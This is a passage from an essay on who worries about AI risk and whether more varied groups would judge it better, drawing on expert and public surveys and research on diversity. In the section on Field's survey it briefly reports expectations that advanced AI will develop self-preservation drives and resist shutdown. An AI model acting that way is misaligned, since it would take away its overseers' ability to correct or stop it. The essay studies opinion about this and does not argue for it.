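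Only 3.4% of the answers to that question named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common concern at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). O'Donovan and colleagues present these results as a corrective to AI safety's focus on speculative, long-term dangers.

The two surveys are compatible. A researcher who thinks that AI has a 5% chance of ending humanity and will certainly help fraudsters can still name fraud as the bigger worry. Answers to the open question also covered about 50 topics, so each topic got a small share. Bias, a central subject of AI ethics, got 4.5%, which does not mean that the other 95% of researchers dismiss it.

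The 3.4% for existential risk also depends on how the team sorted the answers. They had separate topics for alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and people losing their power to act (1.0%). A LessWrong regular would probably have grouped most of these with existential risk. The five topics add up to 12%, or somewhat less if some answers counted under more than one. The combined group would be the most common concern, though still a minority one.

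All these surveys rely on busy people answering an email. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored an invitation from AI Impacts. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Mitchell guessed that junior researchers and people eager to be heard were more likely to reply. The data are also getting old. Researchers who answered in 2023 or 2024 had not yet seen AI prove famous conjectures, and may well answer differently now.

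### Tools or agents

Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (February 2025) surveyed 111 experts, about a tenth of the people Field had emailed. They rated their agreement with nine statements, and their answers tended to fall into two clusters.

People in one cluster saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a misbehaving AI, and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. They also wanted more capable AI sooner. The other cluster, who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent, expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and gave safety research a higher priority.

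In Field's survey, 78% of respondents (77% in the results table) agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks", but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These shares add up to at least 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both statements. Many people who doubt a danger still want someone to look into it, so the 78% is weak evidence that most experts share the forums' fears.

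The agent view relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that nearly any goal gives an AI reason to gain resources and avoid shutdown. Only 21% of respondents knew the term well or fairly well, about 16% knew a little, and 63% had at most heard the name. Field's abstract misreports the 21% as the share who had heard of the term. Although few knew the term, 51% of respondents expected self-preservation drives to emerge in advanced AI, so people can evidently arrive at the idea without it.

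### How much people worry, and about what

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), from the American polling organisation Pew Research Center, is the most careful comparison of experts with the public. Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October. Pew recruited the adults from a random sample of home addresses. The experts lived in the United States, had written or presented work at one of 21 AI conferences, and replied to the survey.

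The public viewed AI much less favorably than the experts did. When Pew asked how the increased use of AI in daily life made people feel, 51% of the public and 15% of the experts said they were more concerned than excited. 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 56% of the experts.

On several specific dangers, though, the public and experts hardly differed. In each group, 55% were extremely or very concerned about biased decisions by AI, and 66% of the public and 70% of experts were that concerned about inaccurate information. The public was far more concerned than experts about losing jobs (56% against 25%) and losing human connection (57% against 37%). Pew did not ask about concern over extinction.

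British data show a similar pattern. O'Donovan and colleagues compared the researchers they surveyed with a 2023 survey of the British public. The three harms both groups chose most often were disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. But 36% of the public, and fewer than 1% of the researchers, thought AI could not have any positive effect on people's lives. The comparison is rough because the researchers came from 92 countries, though the British ones answered much like the rest.

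Much of the difference between researchers and the public is in how much benefit they expect from AI. Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025), whose results O'Donovan and colleagues summarise, surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and found that 41% saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, compared with 21% of the public. Someone who sees both can be quite frightened of AI and still tell a pollster that the benefits outweigh the risks.

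Newer polls confirm that the public's main worries differ from those of forum members. In late 2025 Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans. Job loss was the most common fear in every state, at 64% nationally, and 56% feared that people would come to depend on AI for their thinking. According to *Anthropic 5.2万人调查大曝光！美国人对AI已达成共识* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, respondents worried far more often about AI being used for crime, surveillance and terrorism than about AI acting on its own.

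Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that Americans worry AI will erode basic human abilities and is fundamentally uncontrollable. The second worry resembles the forums' fear of losing control, but "control" can also mean something more ordinary. In Pew's survey, 55% of adults wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives, which might mean being able to refuse a face scan at an airport. A forum member who takes such a figure as support for the takeover argument would be reading too much into it.

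### Gender, race and country

In Pew's data, women in both groups were less enthusiastic about AI than men, and the difference in optimism was wider among experts.

| Answer, from McClain and colleagues | Expert men | Expert women | Men in the public | Women in the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the country | 63% | 36% | 22% | 12% |
| More concerned than excited | 11% | 24% | 46% | 55% |

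Expert women were still more hopeful than men in the general public. Attitudes differed much more between experts and the public than between women and men, whether because of working in AI or whatever leads people to do so. Recruiting more women from existing AI departments would probably make the field somewhat warier of AI, but it would not make the field's attitudes resemble the public's.

Women are also more wary than men of some risks in particular. Expert women were much more concerned than expert men about biased decisions, misuse of personal data and inaccurate information, but about equally concerned about job loss. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, 8% of women and 4% of men named bias as their main worry. These figures give some support to the idea that a group with more women would pay more attention to the harms that AI ethics studies, but they don't show whether it would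 worry more about extinction.

Too few Black and Hispanic experts answered Pew's survey for Pew to report their views separately. Among the public, differences by race were mostly modest. The experts surveyed were far more likely to think that people who design AI take the views of White adults into account at least somewhat well (73%) than to think the same for Black adults (27%) or Hispanic adults (25%).

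Concern about AI varies widely between countries. In *How People Around the World View AI*, published in October 2025, Pew asked people in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned or more excited. In the median country, 34% were more concerned, 16% were more excited and 42% were equally both. About half of Americans and Italians were more concerned than excited, compared with 16% of South Koreans. Because Americans are among the most worried people in the world about AI, a forum with half its users in the United States might contain more worry than one with users spread evenly around the world.

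Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* is based on interviews that an AI conducted with Claude users in 159 countries and 70 languages. Hope and alarm usually appeared in the same person. One Israeli lawyer, for example, saved time by having AI review contracts but feared losing the ability to read them alone. Because everyone interviewed had already chosen to use Claude, the interviews show what kinds of worries exist but not how common they are in any country's population.

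### How the question can reverse the answer

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, runs a regular panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. It puts the same questions to members of the public and to *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The panel answered the questions for the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) between 19 May and 10 June 2026.

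For one question, respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. On this question, the public looks the least worried of the three groups, although it was the gloomiest about AI in Pew's survey.

| Question | Experts | Public |
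|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (McClain and colleagues, 2024) | 15% | 51% |
| Highly concerned about bias in AI decisions (McClain and colleagues, 2024) | 55% | 55% |
| Median probability of a major harmful event by 2050 (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) | 62% | 35% |

The table's three rows are consistent with each other. An engineer may expect at least one deadly failure in a power grid over 25 years and still look forward to better medicine, while a call centre worker may dread next year without ever having thought about power grids. An article about who fears AI more could therefore report any of the three rows accurately.

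The gap between experts and the public can differ between surveys even when the question is repeated. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, a gap of about 16 points. Pew's figures were 56% and 17%, a gap of 39 points. The samples and dates differ, and the answer options may too, so the higher public figure is poor evidence that Americans have become more positive about AI.

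Estimates of extinction risk also depend on wording. Grace and colleagues gave some researchers a version of their question that named the cause of the catastrophe as "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The median answer was 10%, compared with 5% for AI advances in general. These answers are inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which advances in AI could destroy humanity. Naming the cause presumably made the danger easier to imagine. Someone who compared 5% from one survey with 10% from another would see a disagreement when only the wording differed.

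Organisations can also make errors when they report answers. *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the institute's announcement of its panel, reported one result as the experts' probability of rapid AI progress by 2030. The experts had instead predicted what share of the panel would later choose "rapid" as the best description out of three, and their average prediction was 23%. An expert could be sure of that 23% and still see no chance that "rapid" would be the most popular choice, since the most popular of three options must get at least a third. The institute corrected its report after a reader noticed the error.

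### Speed and danger

Some of the disagreement about risk comes from disagreement about how fast AI will improve. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts for the chance that, by 2100, an AI catastrophe kills more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert gave 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly.

Two people could accept both figures and still disagree about the overall risk. Leaving aside the panel's middle scenario, someone who thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance would put the risk at 2.8% (0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 2%), while someone who gives it a 90% chance would put it at 9.2%. The difference comes from their forecasts of AI progress and needn't mean that one of them is more fearful by temperament.

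People in AI safety expect faster progress. Among the 59 safety leaders at the February 2026 meeting, the median estimate was that AI would have an even chance of being able to automate over 90% of jobs by 2033. The institute's experts gave 2050 for AI that outperforms top professionals in all non-physical occupations, assuming it arrives this century. The definitions differ, but the safety leaders gave an earlier date for what looks like the harder task.

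The staff of AI companies are a similar case. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared Anthropic's employees with American adults. It surveyed 1,334 employees and 10,980 adults in August 2026, according to a summary on a Korean developers' forum, PyTorchKR's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). The groups had similar views of what AI can do now, but 91% of staff expected it to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of adults. More than half of the staff, but only 5% of American workers, thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then.

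In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own job also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Sacher and colleagues conclude that staff and the public differ much more over what AI will be able to do than over how that would affect employment. Daily experience may be part of the reason. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of the staff and 26% of the public said it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less. Anthropic's employees write a lot of software, where AI helps most, and they also have a financial interest in believing their product will succeed.

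The survey measured what people expect from AI, not whether they fear it, and someone who expects powerful AI may welcome or dread it. That may be why descriptions of "insiders" conflict. Yam described the gap between a worried public and optimistic AI experts as "night and day". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports the opposite, that many people who build AI fear it could destroy humanity, while most people find it only modestly useful. Yam was talking about Pew's conference authors, and Axios mainly about the leading AI companies, where ideas from the forums have had more influence.

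### The white male effect

The forums' worry about AI is surprising given research on how people perceive danger. In 1994 James Flynn, Paul Slovic and C. K. Mertz published a survey in which about 1,500 Americans rated 25 hazards, such as nuclear waste and chemical pollution. On average, White men rated every hazard as less risky than White women or men and women of other races did. Researchers call this the *white male effect*, and later American studies have found it for many other hazards.

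About 30% of the White men in the 1994 survey rated the risks from the hazards as extremely low, which pulled down the average for White men even though most of them were not especially relaxed. The 30% had more education and higher incomes than the other respondents, were more conservative, trusted experts and authorities more, and cared less about equality.

Researchers have proposed two main explanations. One is that White men in America have had more control over dangerous technologies, gained more from them and suffered less of the harm. The other, which Dan Kahan and colleagues proposed in 2007, is that people play down a danger when taking it seriously would threaten their standing, as when an executive dismisses a warning about the industry that made them rich. In a survey, Kahan's team found that the effect was strongest among White men who favoured hierarchy and individual self-reliance.

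LessWrong's members worry about AI more than either account might lead one to expect from a community of mostly White, well-educated men who work with computers. Male experts do fit the expected pattern in their answers to Pew's questions. Politics may be part of the reason for the difference, since the calm 30% were unusually conservative and hardly any LessWrong members are. But more than a quarter of LessWrong's 2024 respondents were libertarians, and Kahan's theory would predict that people who prize self-reliance worry less.

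The type of danger probably matters more. A White man with savings can expect to escape many effects of a biased hiring program or a polluted river, but not human extinction. If White men are calmer because they are relatively safe, they should be calmer about dangers that fall on other people, but not about a disaster that kills everyone. Forum users might then still show the white male effect by spending so little time discussing discrimination and surveillance. Nobody seems to have tested this by asking them to rate a standard list of hazards.

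### Joining because of the worry

A simpler explanation is *selection by belief*. People join a community about AI risk because they already worry about it, so its members can be very worried even if similar people outside it usually aren't.

A forum can consist mostly of men who are very worried about AI even if men are less likely than women to be very worried. For example, in a group of 800 male and 200 female programmers, if 5% of the men and 10% of the women are very worried, that makes 40 men and 20 women. If they all join a forum and nobody else does, two thirds of its members will be men. The same kind of selection could fill a forum with anxious White men without any change in how much the average White man worries.

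The example doesn't fully explain why women's share of LessWrong is only 12%. Worried men must also be more likely than worried women to find the forum, or to like it once they are there.

Differences within the field fit this account. The safety researchers in Field's survey scored 1.57 on a five-point scale of agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated, compared with 3.27 for academics. Only about ten safety researchers took part, most from a fellowship for people who already wanted to work on AI risk. *Existential risk from AI survey results* covers an older survey of 44 people working on the problem. One reader had correctly predicted that staff of Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, would give much higher estimates of the risk than everyone else. MIRI is known for its pessimism, so pessimists have a good reason to apply there.

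The same figures would appear if joining these communities made people worried. Newcomers spend months reading arguments for doom among friends who believe them. Field found that respondents who knew the terms of AI safety were more worried about AI. For example, 15% of those familiar with *scalable oversight*, the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, agreed that people can always switch off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that sceptics may not know the research. But people who fear AI have more reason to read about it, so their worry could equally have led them to learn the terms.

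Field also ran a small experiment in which each respondent read one of four randomly assigned passages. Three were warnings about technology, and one was an ordinary magazine article about AI. Opinions hardly changed, whichever passage people read. This is slight evidence against the idea that arguments create the worry, but reading one text for a few minutes is very different from spending a year on LessWrong, and only 87 people reached this part of the survey.

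Selection by belief also affects AI researchers. Someone who thought at 20 that AI would probably be a disaster had good reason not to spend a career making it more capable, so AI researchers are likely to be more hopeful than others who understand the subject equally well. The medians of 25% among safety leaders and 5% among AI researchers may each partly reflect who chose which job. Averaging the two would not remove the problem, because the result would depend on how many people from each group answered.

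## Would a more varied group reach better conclusions?

A varied group has an advantage if its members make different mistakes, because different mistakes partly cancel out when people pool their judgements. It is harder to say whether recruiting more women, people from other countries or anthropologists would make the mistakes in AI risk discussion more varied. In ordinary workplaces, varied teams have done only very slightly better on average than uniform ones, and there seems to be no comparable test for predictions of AI catastrophe.

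### How shared mistakes survive averaging

Suppose n people each estimate the year in which AI will be able to do most office jobs. Nobody has a consistent tendency to guess too early or too late. Each person's error has variance σ² (its average squared size), and r is the correlation between any two people's errors. To find the variance of the group's average, add n variances of σ² to n(n − 1) covariances of rσ², then divide by n². The result simplifies to:

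σ²(r + (1 − r)/n)

As more people join, (1 − r)/n shrinks towards zero, but r stays the same. So 100 people whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 do about five times worse than ten people with independent errors, and even a million of them would still be above 0.5σ².

| Group | Variance of the group's error |
|---|---|
| 10 people with independent errors | 0.1σ² |
| 100 people correlated at 0.5 | 0.505σ² |
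| The same 100 plus one independent outsider, all weighted equally | 0.495σ² |
| The same 100 plus one independent outsider who gets half the weight | 0.376σ² |

In the last two rows, the outsider is exactly as accurate as a typical member. Such a person could help the group a lot, but only with far more influence than one vote in 101. An organisation that recruits unusual people but gives each of them an ordinary share of influence will gain almost nothing. On LessWrong, newcomers' votes count for less than veterans', so a newcomer's share is even smaller.

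The outsider must also be reasonably accurate. If one forum member and one independent outsider average their estimates, the result is more accurate than the member's own estimate only if the outsider's error variance is less than three times the member's. An outsider can therefore be less accurate than the member, within that limit, and still improve the estimate.

In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985), Clemen and Winkler concluded that the value of adding more sources can fall very rapidly. By their formula, n experts with correlation r provide as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones, so 100 experts correlated at 0.5 are equivalent to about two. In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu collected correlations between experts from earlier studies. These correlations were 0.60 among staff at *Time* magazine forecasting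 its page numbers, 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling.

Those figures are for judgements, though, and competent people agree partly because they are right. The correlation between their errors is probably lower.

Experts' judgements are correlated because experts have similar training, see the same data, use the same methods and read each other's work. This all applies to people who learned about AI risk from the same few books and forums. In Broomell and Budescu's model, the correlation between experts' judgements depends especially on the correlation between the pieces of evidence they use. A sociologist and a programmer who both rely on the same AI companies' reports may therefore make the same mistakes despite their different training.

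### When a wide spread of opinion helps

Advocates of diversity often cite an identity that Scott Page, a social scientist at the University of Michigan, calls the Diversity Prediction Theorem:

squared error of the average = average squared error − spread of the estimates

The spread is the average squared distance between each estimate and the group's average. Suppose three people estimate a quantity as 10, 20 and 60, and the true value is 25. Their average is 30, which is off by 5, so the group's squared error is 25. The individual squared errors are 225, 25 and 1,225, which average 491.7. The estimates are 20, 10 and 30 away from the group's average, so the spread is 466.7. Subtracting the spread from the average individual squared error gives the group's squared error of 25.

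Because the spread can't be negative, the group's squared error is never larger than the average of its members' squared errors, but it can easily be larger than the best member's. In this example, it equals the squared error of the person who said 20.

Adding someone who disagrees with the group doesn't always improve its estimate, because a new member changes both terms in the identity, the average squared error and the spread. If a fourth person says 90, the spread rises from 466.7 to 1,025, but the average squared error rises to 1,425, so the group's squared error rises from 25 to 400. If the fourth person says 10, repeating an estimate the group already has, the spread falls to 425 and the group gets the answer exactly right.

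Romaniega (2023) points out in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* that Page made this mistake in a lecture when he said that a crowd can be badly wrong only if its members think alike. As the group with the estimate of 90 shows, a crowd can disagree widely and still be badly wrong. Page was more careful in a later book, where he advised against picking a group simply for the widest spread.

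For AI catastrophe, the spread is the only term in the identity that anyone can calculate today. Safety leaders gave 25% and AI researchers gave 5%, which is a wide gap, but nobody can tell from it how far off the average is.

### Does diversity beat ability?

Hong and Page (2004) made a bolder claim in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. They imagined people looking for the best solution to a problem, such as the most efficient engine design. Each person has a search method that leads from any starting design to a stopping point. When one person gets stuck, another takes over, and the group stops only when nobody can find an improvement.

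Their theorem rests on several assumptions:

- Everyone ranks the solutions in the same way, and one solution is the best.
- Nobody ever makes a solution worse.
- Nobody working alone finds the best solution from every starting point.
- Whenever a solution is not the best, someone in the population can move on from it.
- One person performs better on average than everyone else.

Hong and Page considered groups drawn at random from this population, where the same person can be drawn more than once. They proved that, at some group sizes, a random group outperforms an equally large group of the top performers from a bigger draw. A large enough random group will find the best solution because it will include everyone it needs to get past each sticking point. In a large enough draw, the top performers will all be copies of the single best person, so they will all get stuck in the same places.

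The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), objected that this is close to assuming the conclusion. Thompson's example has six problem solvers, one for each face of a die. Rolling the die 50 times will almost certainly produce a group that includes all six. Rolling it 10,000 times and keeping the best 50 will almost certainly produce 50 copies of the best one. Unsurprisingly, all six do better together than one does alone. But an employer can't hire 50 copies of an applicant, and real people with the same training would still divide up the work.

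Thompson also found that the theorem fails if two solutions can be equally good, because people may then swap one for the other without making progress. Ruling out such ties repairs the theorem, but Thompson considers the repaired version trivial.

Hong and Page also ran a simulation that did not rely on copies of agents. They gave 2,000 points on a circle random values between 0 and 100. Each agent had three numbers that determined how many steps ahead it looked for a higher value. Groups of ten random agents averaged 94.5 over 50 trials, while groups of the ten best agents averaged 92.6. Thompson reproduced the result but attributed it to randomness, because groups chosen to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure did worse than typical random groups.

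That explanation has not held up well. In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) ran the simulation 1,000 times, and the random groups won 97.6% of the time. They then built groups whose members covered as many different step lengths as possible. These groups did better than the random ones, so the variety of methods seems to be what helped.

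Grim and colleagues also found a serious limit on the result. The values in the original simulation were random, so the "best" agents on one problem were just the luckiest, and were no more likely than any others to do well on the next. When they gave neighbouring points similar values, skill carried over between problems, and groups of the best agents did slightly better than random groups. Random groups did better again when the agents had a larger range of possible methods.

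Romaniega modified the theorem so that people can disagree and one member of the diverse group makes one solution worse. The able group then wins, the opposite of the original result. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, which also replicated the models, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that these models can't reliably show when.

Some work on AI risk fits the assumptions much better than the rest. For example, if a researcher proposes a way to supervise a powerful AI and someone else finds a trick that defeats it, everyone can see that the trick works. People with varied methods should be useful there, since only one of them needs to succeed. But nobody can test a plan for controlling a superintelligence by trying it and scoring the result, and researchers in AI safety and AI ethics don't agree on which outcomes would be best.

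The theorem also concerns differences in method, which may not go with differences in sex or nationality. Hong and Page made this distinction and warned that groups with mixed identities often have more conflict and less trust. In *Making the Difference* (2007), Page told managers more confidently that organisations with diverse employees often perform best.

### Criticism from people with other assumptions

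Estimates can be averaged, but much of the argument about AI risk is about reasons. In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), the philosopher Helen Longino offered an account of why variety might improve reasoning. She argued that evidence supports a hypothesis only in combination with background assumptions. For example, the same chipped stones fit two accounts of human evolution. An archaeologist who assumes that men's hunting drove it will see them as hunting tools, while one who assumes that women's gathering drove it will see them as tools for digging up and preparing plants.

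If everyone in a field shares an assumption, they may not notice they are relying on it. So Longino treated objectivity as a property of communities more than of individuals. A community is objective to the extent that it has public places for criticism, changes its views in response, shares some standards for judging arguments, and treats its members as intellectual equals. Longino later called this last condition "tempered" equality, because people differ in knowledge and ability.

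The forums meet some of these conditions better than most academic fields do. Anyone can read the arguments, and critics can reply within hours. The forums do worse on equality, because members who have received more upvotes, or karma, get stronger votes. Karma partly reflects skill, so a defender could call this tempering, but it also measures popularity with existing members, who are the people least likely to notice a shared assumption.

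In Longino's argument, a group needs people with different assumptions, and demographic variety is only an indirect way of finding them. *Standpoint theory* gives social position a larger role. Its developers, including Nancy Hartsock, Sandra Harding and Patricia Hill Collins, argued that people with less power can be better placed to understand some parts of society. Collins wrote about Black women who worked as servants in White households and saw their employers' private lives up close, while the employers knew little about the women's lives. Most standpoint theorists add that people gain this advantage only by reflecting on their position, usually together.

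The main objection is that the theory undermines itself. If everyone's knowledge depends on their social position, there seems to be no neutral position from which to judge the servant's view better than the employer's. People in the same position also disagree. Defenders can reply that the claim applies to particular subjects and that researchers can check it. For instance, a researcher could find out whether benefit claimants notice errors in a welfare algorithm before its designers do.

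This reply works well for harms that people have already suffered. Someone whose application a hiring program rejected for no good reason knows something its designers may not. The reply is less useful for AI takeover, which nobody has lived through. People who have lived under an unaccountable government might still have useful ideas about how those in power escape control, but it is unknown whether this would make them better at predicting what an AI will do.

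### What studies of teams have found

Wallrich, Opara and colleagues (2024), in *The relationship between team diversity and team performance*, combined 2,638 results from 615 reports after searching in 13 languages. Diversity could help a team because people with different knowledge bring more ideas to a task, or hurt it because people tend to favour those like themselves, which can cause conflict. Individual studies had produced conflicting results. One linked ethnic diversity in American federal agencies to better performance, and another linked it to worse.

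| Kind of diversity | Examples | Earlier meta-analyses | Wallrich and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic | Age, nationality | Very small, mostly negative | Positive, below 0.1 |
| Job-related | Job function, time in the organisation | Very small, mostly positive | Positive, below 0.1 |
| Cognitive | Personality, level of education | Very small, mostly negative | Positive, below 0.1 |

The last column describes the correlation between diversity and team performance. A correlation of 0.1, which is higher than the true figure, would mean that the more diverse of two randomly chosen teams did better about 53% of the time. Wallrich and colleagues conclude that widespread gains in performance may not be the best argument for diversity programmes, and note that the moral and legal case for equal opportunities doesn't depend on such gains.

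The correlations were more positive when tasks were complex or required creativity, and in cultures that are less collectivist and less deferential to authority. AI risk research in California or London meets all these conditions, so the benefit there may be larger than average. But Wallrich and colleagues found few circumstances in which the correlations were substantial.

Job-related diversity is the closest of the three to a mix of disciplines, and it has a slightly better record than demographic diversity in the older analyses. Demographic differences may also have a social downside. Traylor, Dinh and colleagues combined 406 results from 38,304 teams and found that demographic diversity was associated with more *social categorisation*, the tendency to divide colleagues into "us" and "them".

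Most of this research compares teams that work together on shared tasks. A forum is not such a team, and its critics worry about a mistake that thousands of people share for years. A measure of average performance could easily miss that mistake. A field might consistently do excellent work while relying on a false premise, and adding a few people to each team wouldn't necessarily expose it.

### Debates between worried and unworried people

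The Forecasting Research Institute has come closest to testing what happens when people who disagree about AI risk have to talk to each other. From June to October 2022, it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, some on AI and others on dangers such as nuclear war and pandemics. Participants forecast alone, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and then in mixed teams. The organisers offered rewards for persuasive explanations as well as accurate forecasts.

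After four months, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Neither group had changed the other's views much.

The institute then tried a smaller, more intensive format, the *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. In 2023, 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks reading and debating. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's figure was still about 167 times the sceptics'. Many participants said they had changed their minds for reasons other than the arguments they heard in the project.

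Part of the disagreement was about timing. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30% to a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%. The sceptics mostly thought that such a large change would take longer. They were also slow to accept arguments for a fast one, perhaps because superforecasters have often done well by predicting slow change.

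The two projects are evidence against the idea that bringing different people together will produce agreement. Mixing people may still be useful. The participants may have understood the question better afterwards without changing their estimates, and nobody can say until 2100 whose estimate was closer. The organisers also mixed people by opinion and forecasting record, not by sex, class or country, so the results are weak evidence about the effects of demographic variety.

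Some of the tournament's short-term questions now have answers, which show that two very different groups can make the same mistake. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. In 2022 the superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance by 2025, and the experts 8.6%. Averaging the two groups would have given about 5%, which is hardly better. A mixed group can cancel out errors only if some members err in the other direction, and here almost everyone underestimated the speed of progress.

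### The case for varied backgrounds, and the case against

Some people in AI safety have long argued that the field needs other kinds of expertise. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI, pointed out that many plans for aligning AI rely on people to judge its answers. In one such plan, two AIs debate a question in front of a human judge, in the hope that the truth is easier to defend than a lie. Whether this works depends on how people reason and what fools them. Irving and Askell proposed testing the plan with people playing both AIs, which requires someone who knows how to run experiments on people.

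*The Elephant in the Room* (2024) makes the broader proposal of treating alignment as a social science problem. Social scientists already have many models for understanding and influencing behaviour, and some may apply to AI. Teams would first agree on a good outcome for people and AI, then set out what they did and didn't know, and bring in people from varied backgrounds to deal with problems as they arose. How well social science models apply to AI is uncertain, because wages and prison sentences influence people in ways that may have no counterpart in a language model.

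Another argument for variety is that the field is young. Biologists can safely ignore someone who wants to revive Lamarck's ideas because experiments settled most of the relevant questions long ago, but much of the theory of AI risk has had no comparable test. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, argued that some classic writing had confused two events: a sudden leap from today's systems to human-level AI, and a sudden leap from there to superintelligence. People arguing for the second often took the first for granted. Garfinkel already worked in the field, so insiders can catch some of its mistakes, but years passed before anyone set out this one clearly.

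Opponents of broader participation worry that it would dilute expertise. They are right up to a point, since adding a sufficiently inaccurate newcomer's estimate makes an average worse. Using simulations and 90 sets of past data, the psychologists Albert Mannes, Jack Soll and Richard Larrick found in 2014 that averaging the estimates of five knowledgeable judges gave very accurate results in a wide range of conditions. But choosing those five requires evidence of who is knowledgeable. For AI catastrophe there is no record of past predictions to check, and the experts who would choose the judges belong to the groups whose judgement is in dispute.

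Broader participation also takes time, which people who expect dangerous AI within a few years feel they don't have. But a short timeline also leaves the field less time to recover from a shared mistake.

A third worry is politicisation. If AI safety organisations recruited by adopting the language and causes of the American left, they might attract more women and ethnic minorities while driving away the few conservatives they have. Their membership would then vary more by sex and race but even less by politics. Legislators on the right might also stop listening to them. Organisations can avoid some of this by advertising more widely and asking for outside criticism without taking positions on unrelated disputes.

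Some sceptics point out that engineers and entrepreneurs developed radio and the computer without consulting many farmers or landscape architects, who bought the products once they were useful. The usual answer is that a radio did not take on its inventors' opinions, whereas developers train chatbots to follow particular ideas of what is helpful or harmful. The sceptics can reply, correctly, that language models learn from text by people with almost every worldview, but a small number of people still decide which of those worldviews the finished product should favour.

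Drug trials are a more useful comparison. From 1977 to 1993, American regulators advised drug companies to leave women who could become pregnant out of early trials. In 2013 they halved the recommended dose of the sleeping drug zolpidem for women, whose bodies clear it more slowly. Leaving women out of trials had hidden this difference, but researchers needed data from women to find it, and male researchers could also have collected that data. An AI company may likewise learn more by testing its product on people in Nigeria than by hiring one Nigerian engineer, although the engineer may be the one who thinks of running the test.

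### Better answers and the right to a say

Suppose engineers have found the best site for a reservoir, and building there would flood a village. Consulting the villagers may not improve the choice of site, but most people would still think they should have a say because they would lose their homes. This is a claim about *legitimacy*, or who has the right to decide, and it can hold even when consultation doesn't make the conclusion more accurate.

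The philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that people who know better therefore have the right to rule. A doctor may know what a patient should eat without having any authority to make the patient eat it. Similarly, AI safety researchers could be right about the risk of takeover and still have no right to decide for everyone how much risk to accept or how much surveillance to tolerate to reduce it.

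Many critics of the forums, including Cremer and Kemp, worry both that a narrow group will misjudge the risks and that it will impose its values on everyone else. These are separate claims, so evidence against one doesn't weaken the other. If varied teams perform no better than uniform ones, that weakens the case for variety as a way to get better answers, but not the case for giving the people affected a vote.

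The two claims also lead to different remedies. To catch its own errors, a forum needs a few well-informed critics who don't share its assumptions and have real influence, whether or not they represent anyone. Legitimacy requires those who hold power to answer to the people affected, and a more varied forum would not achieve this. A Kenyan who joins LessWrong has no mandate from other Kenyans. People don't need anyone's permission to argue about AI online, so the demand for legitimacy applies much more strongly to the companies, funders and governments that act on those arguments.

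Accuracy and legitimacy can conflict. Voters might accept a danger that the best-informed people consider intolerable, or ban a technology that would have saved many lives. People not yet born have a great deal at stake, particularly if longtermists are right, but they cannot vote. A democrat can accept that the public will sometimes get AI wrong and still object to letting a few hundred specialists decide, just as someone can object to a dictator who is wise.

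## What has been done to widen participation, and has it worked?

Several programmes have brought people into AI safety who would probably not have found it through the forums. Their organisers have mostly measured whether participants liked the experience and changed their career plans. There is much less evidence that newcomers changed what people in the field study or believe, and the best of it comes from programmes for researchers in other sciences.

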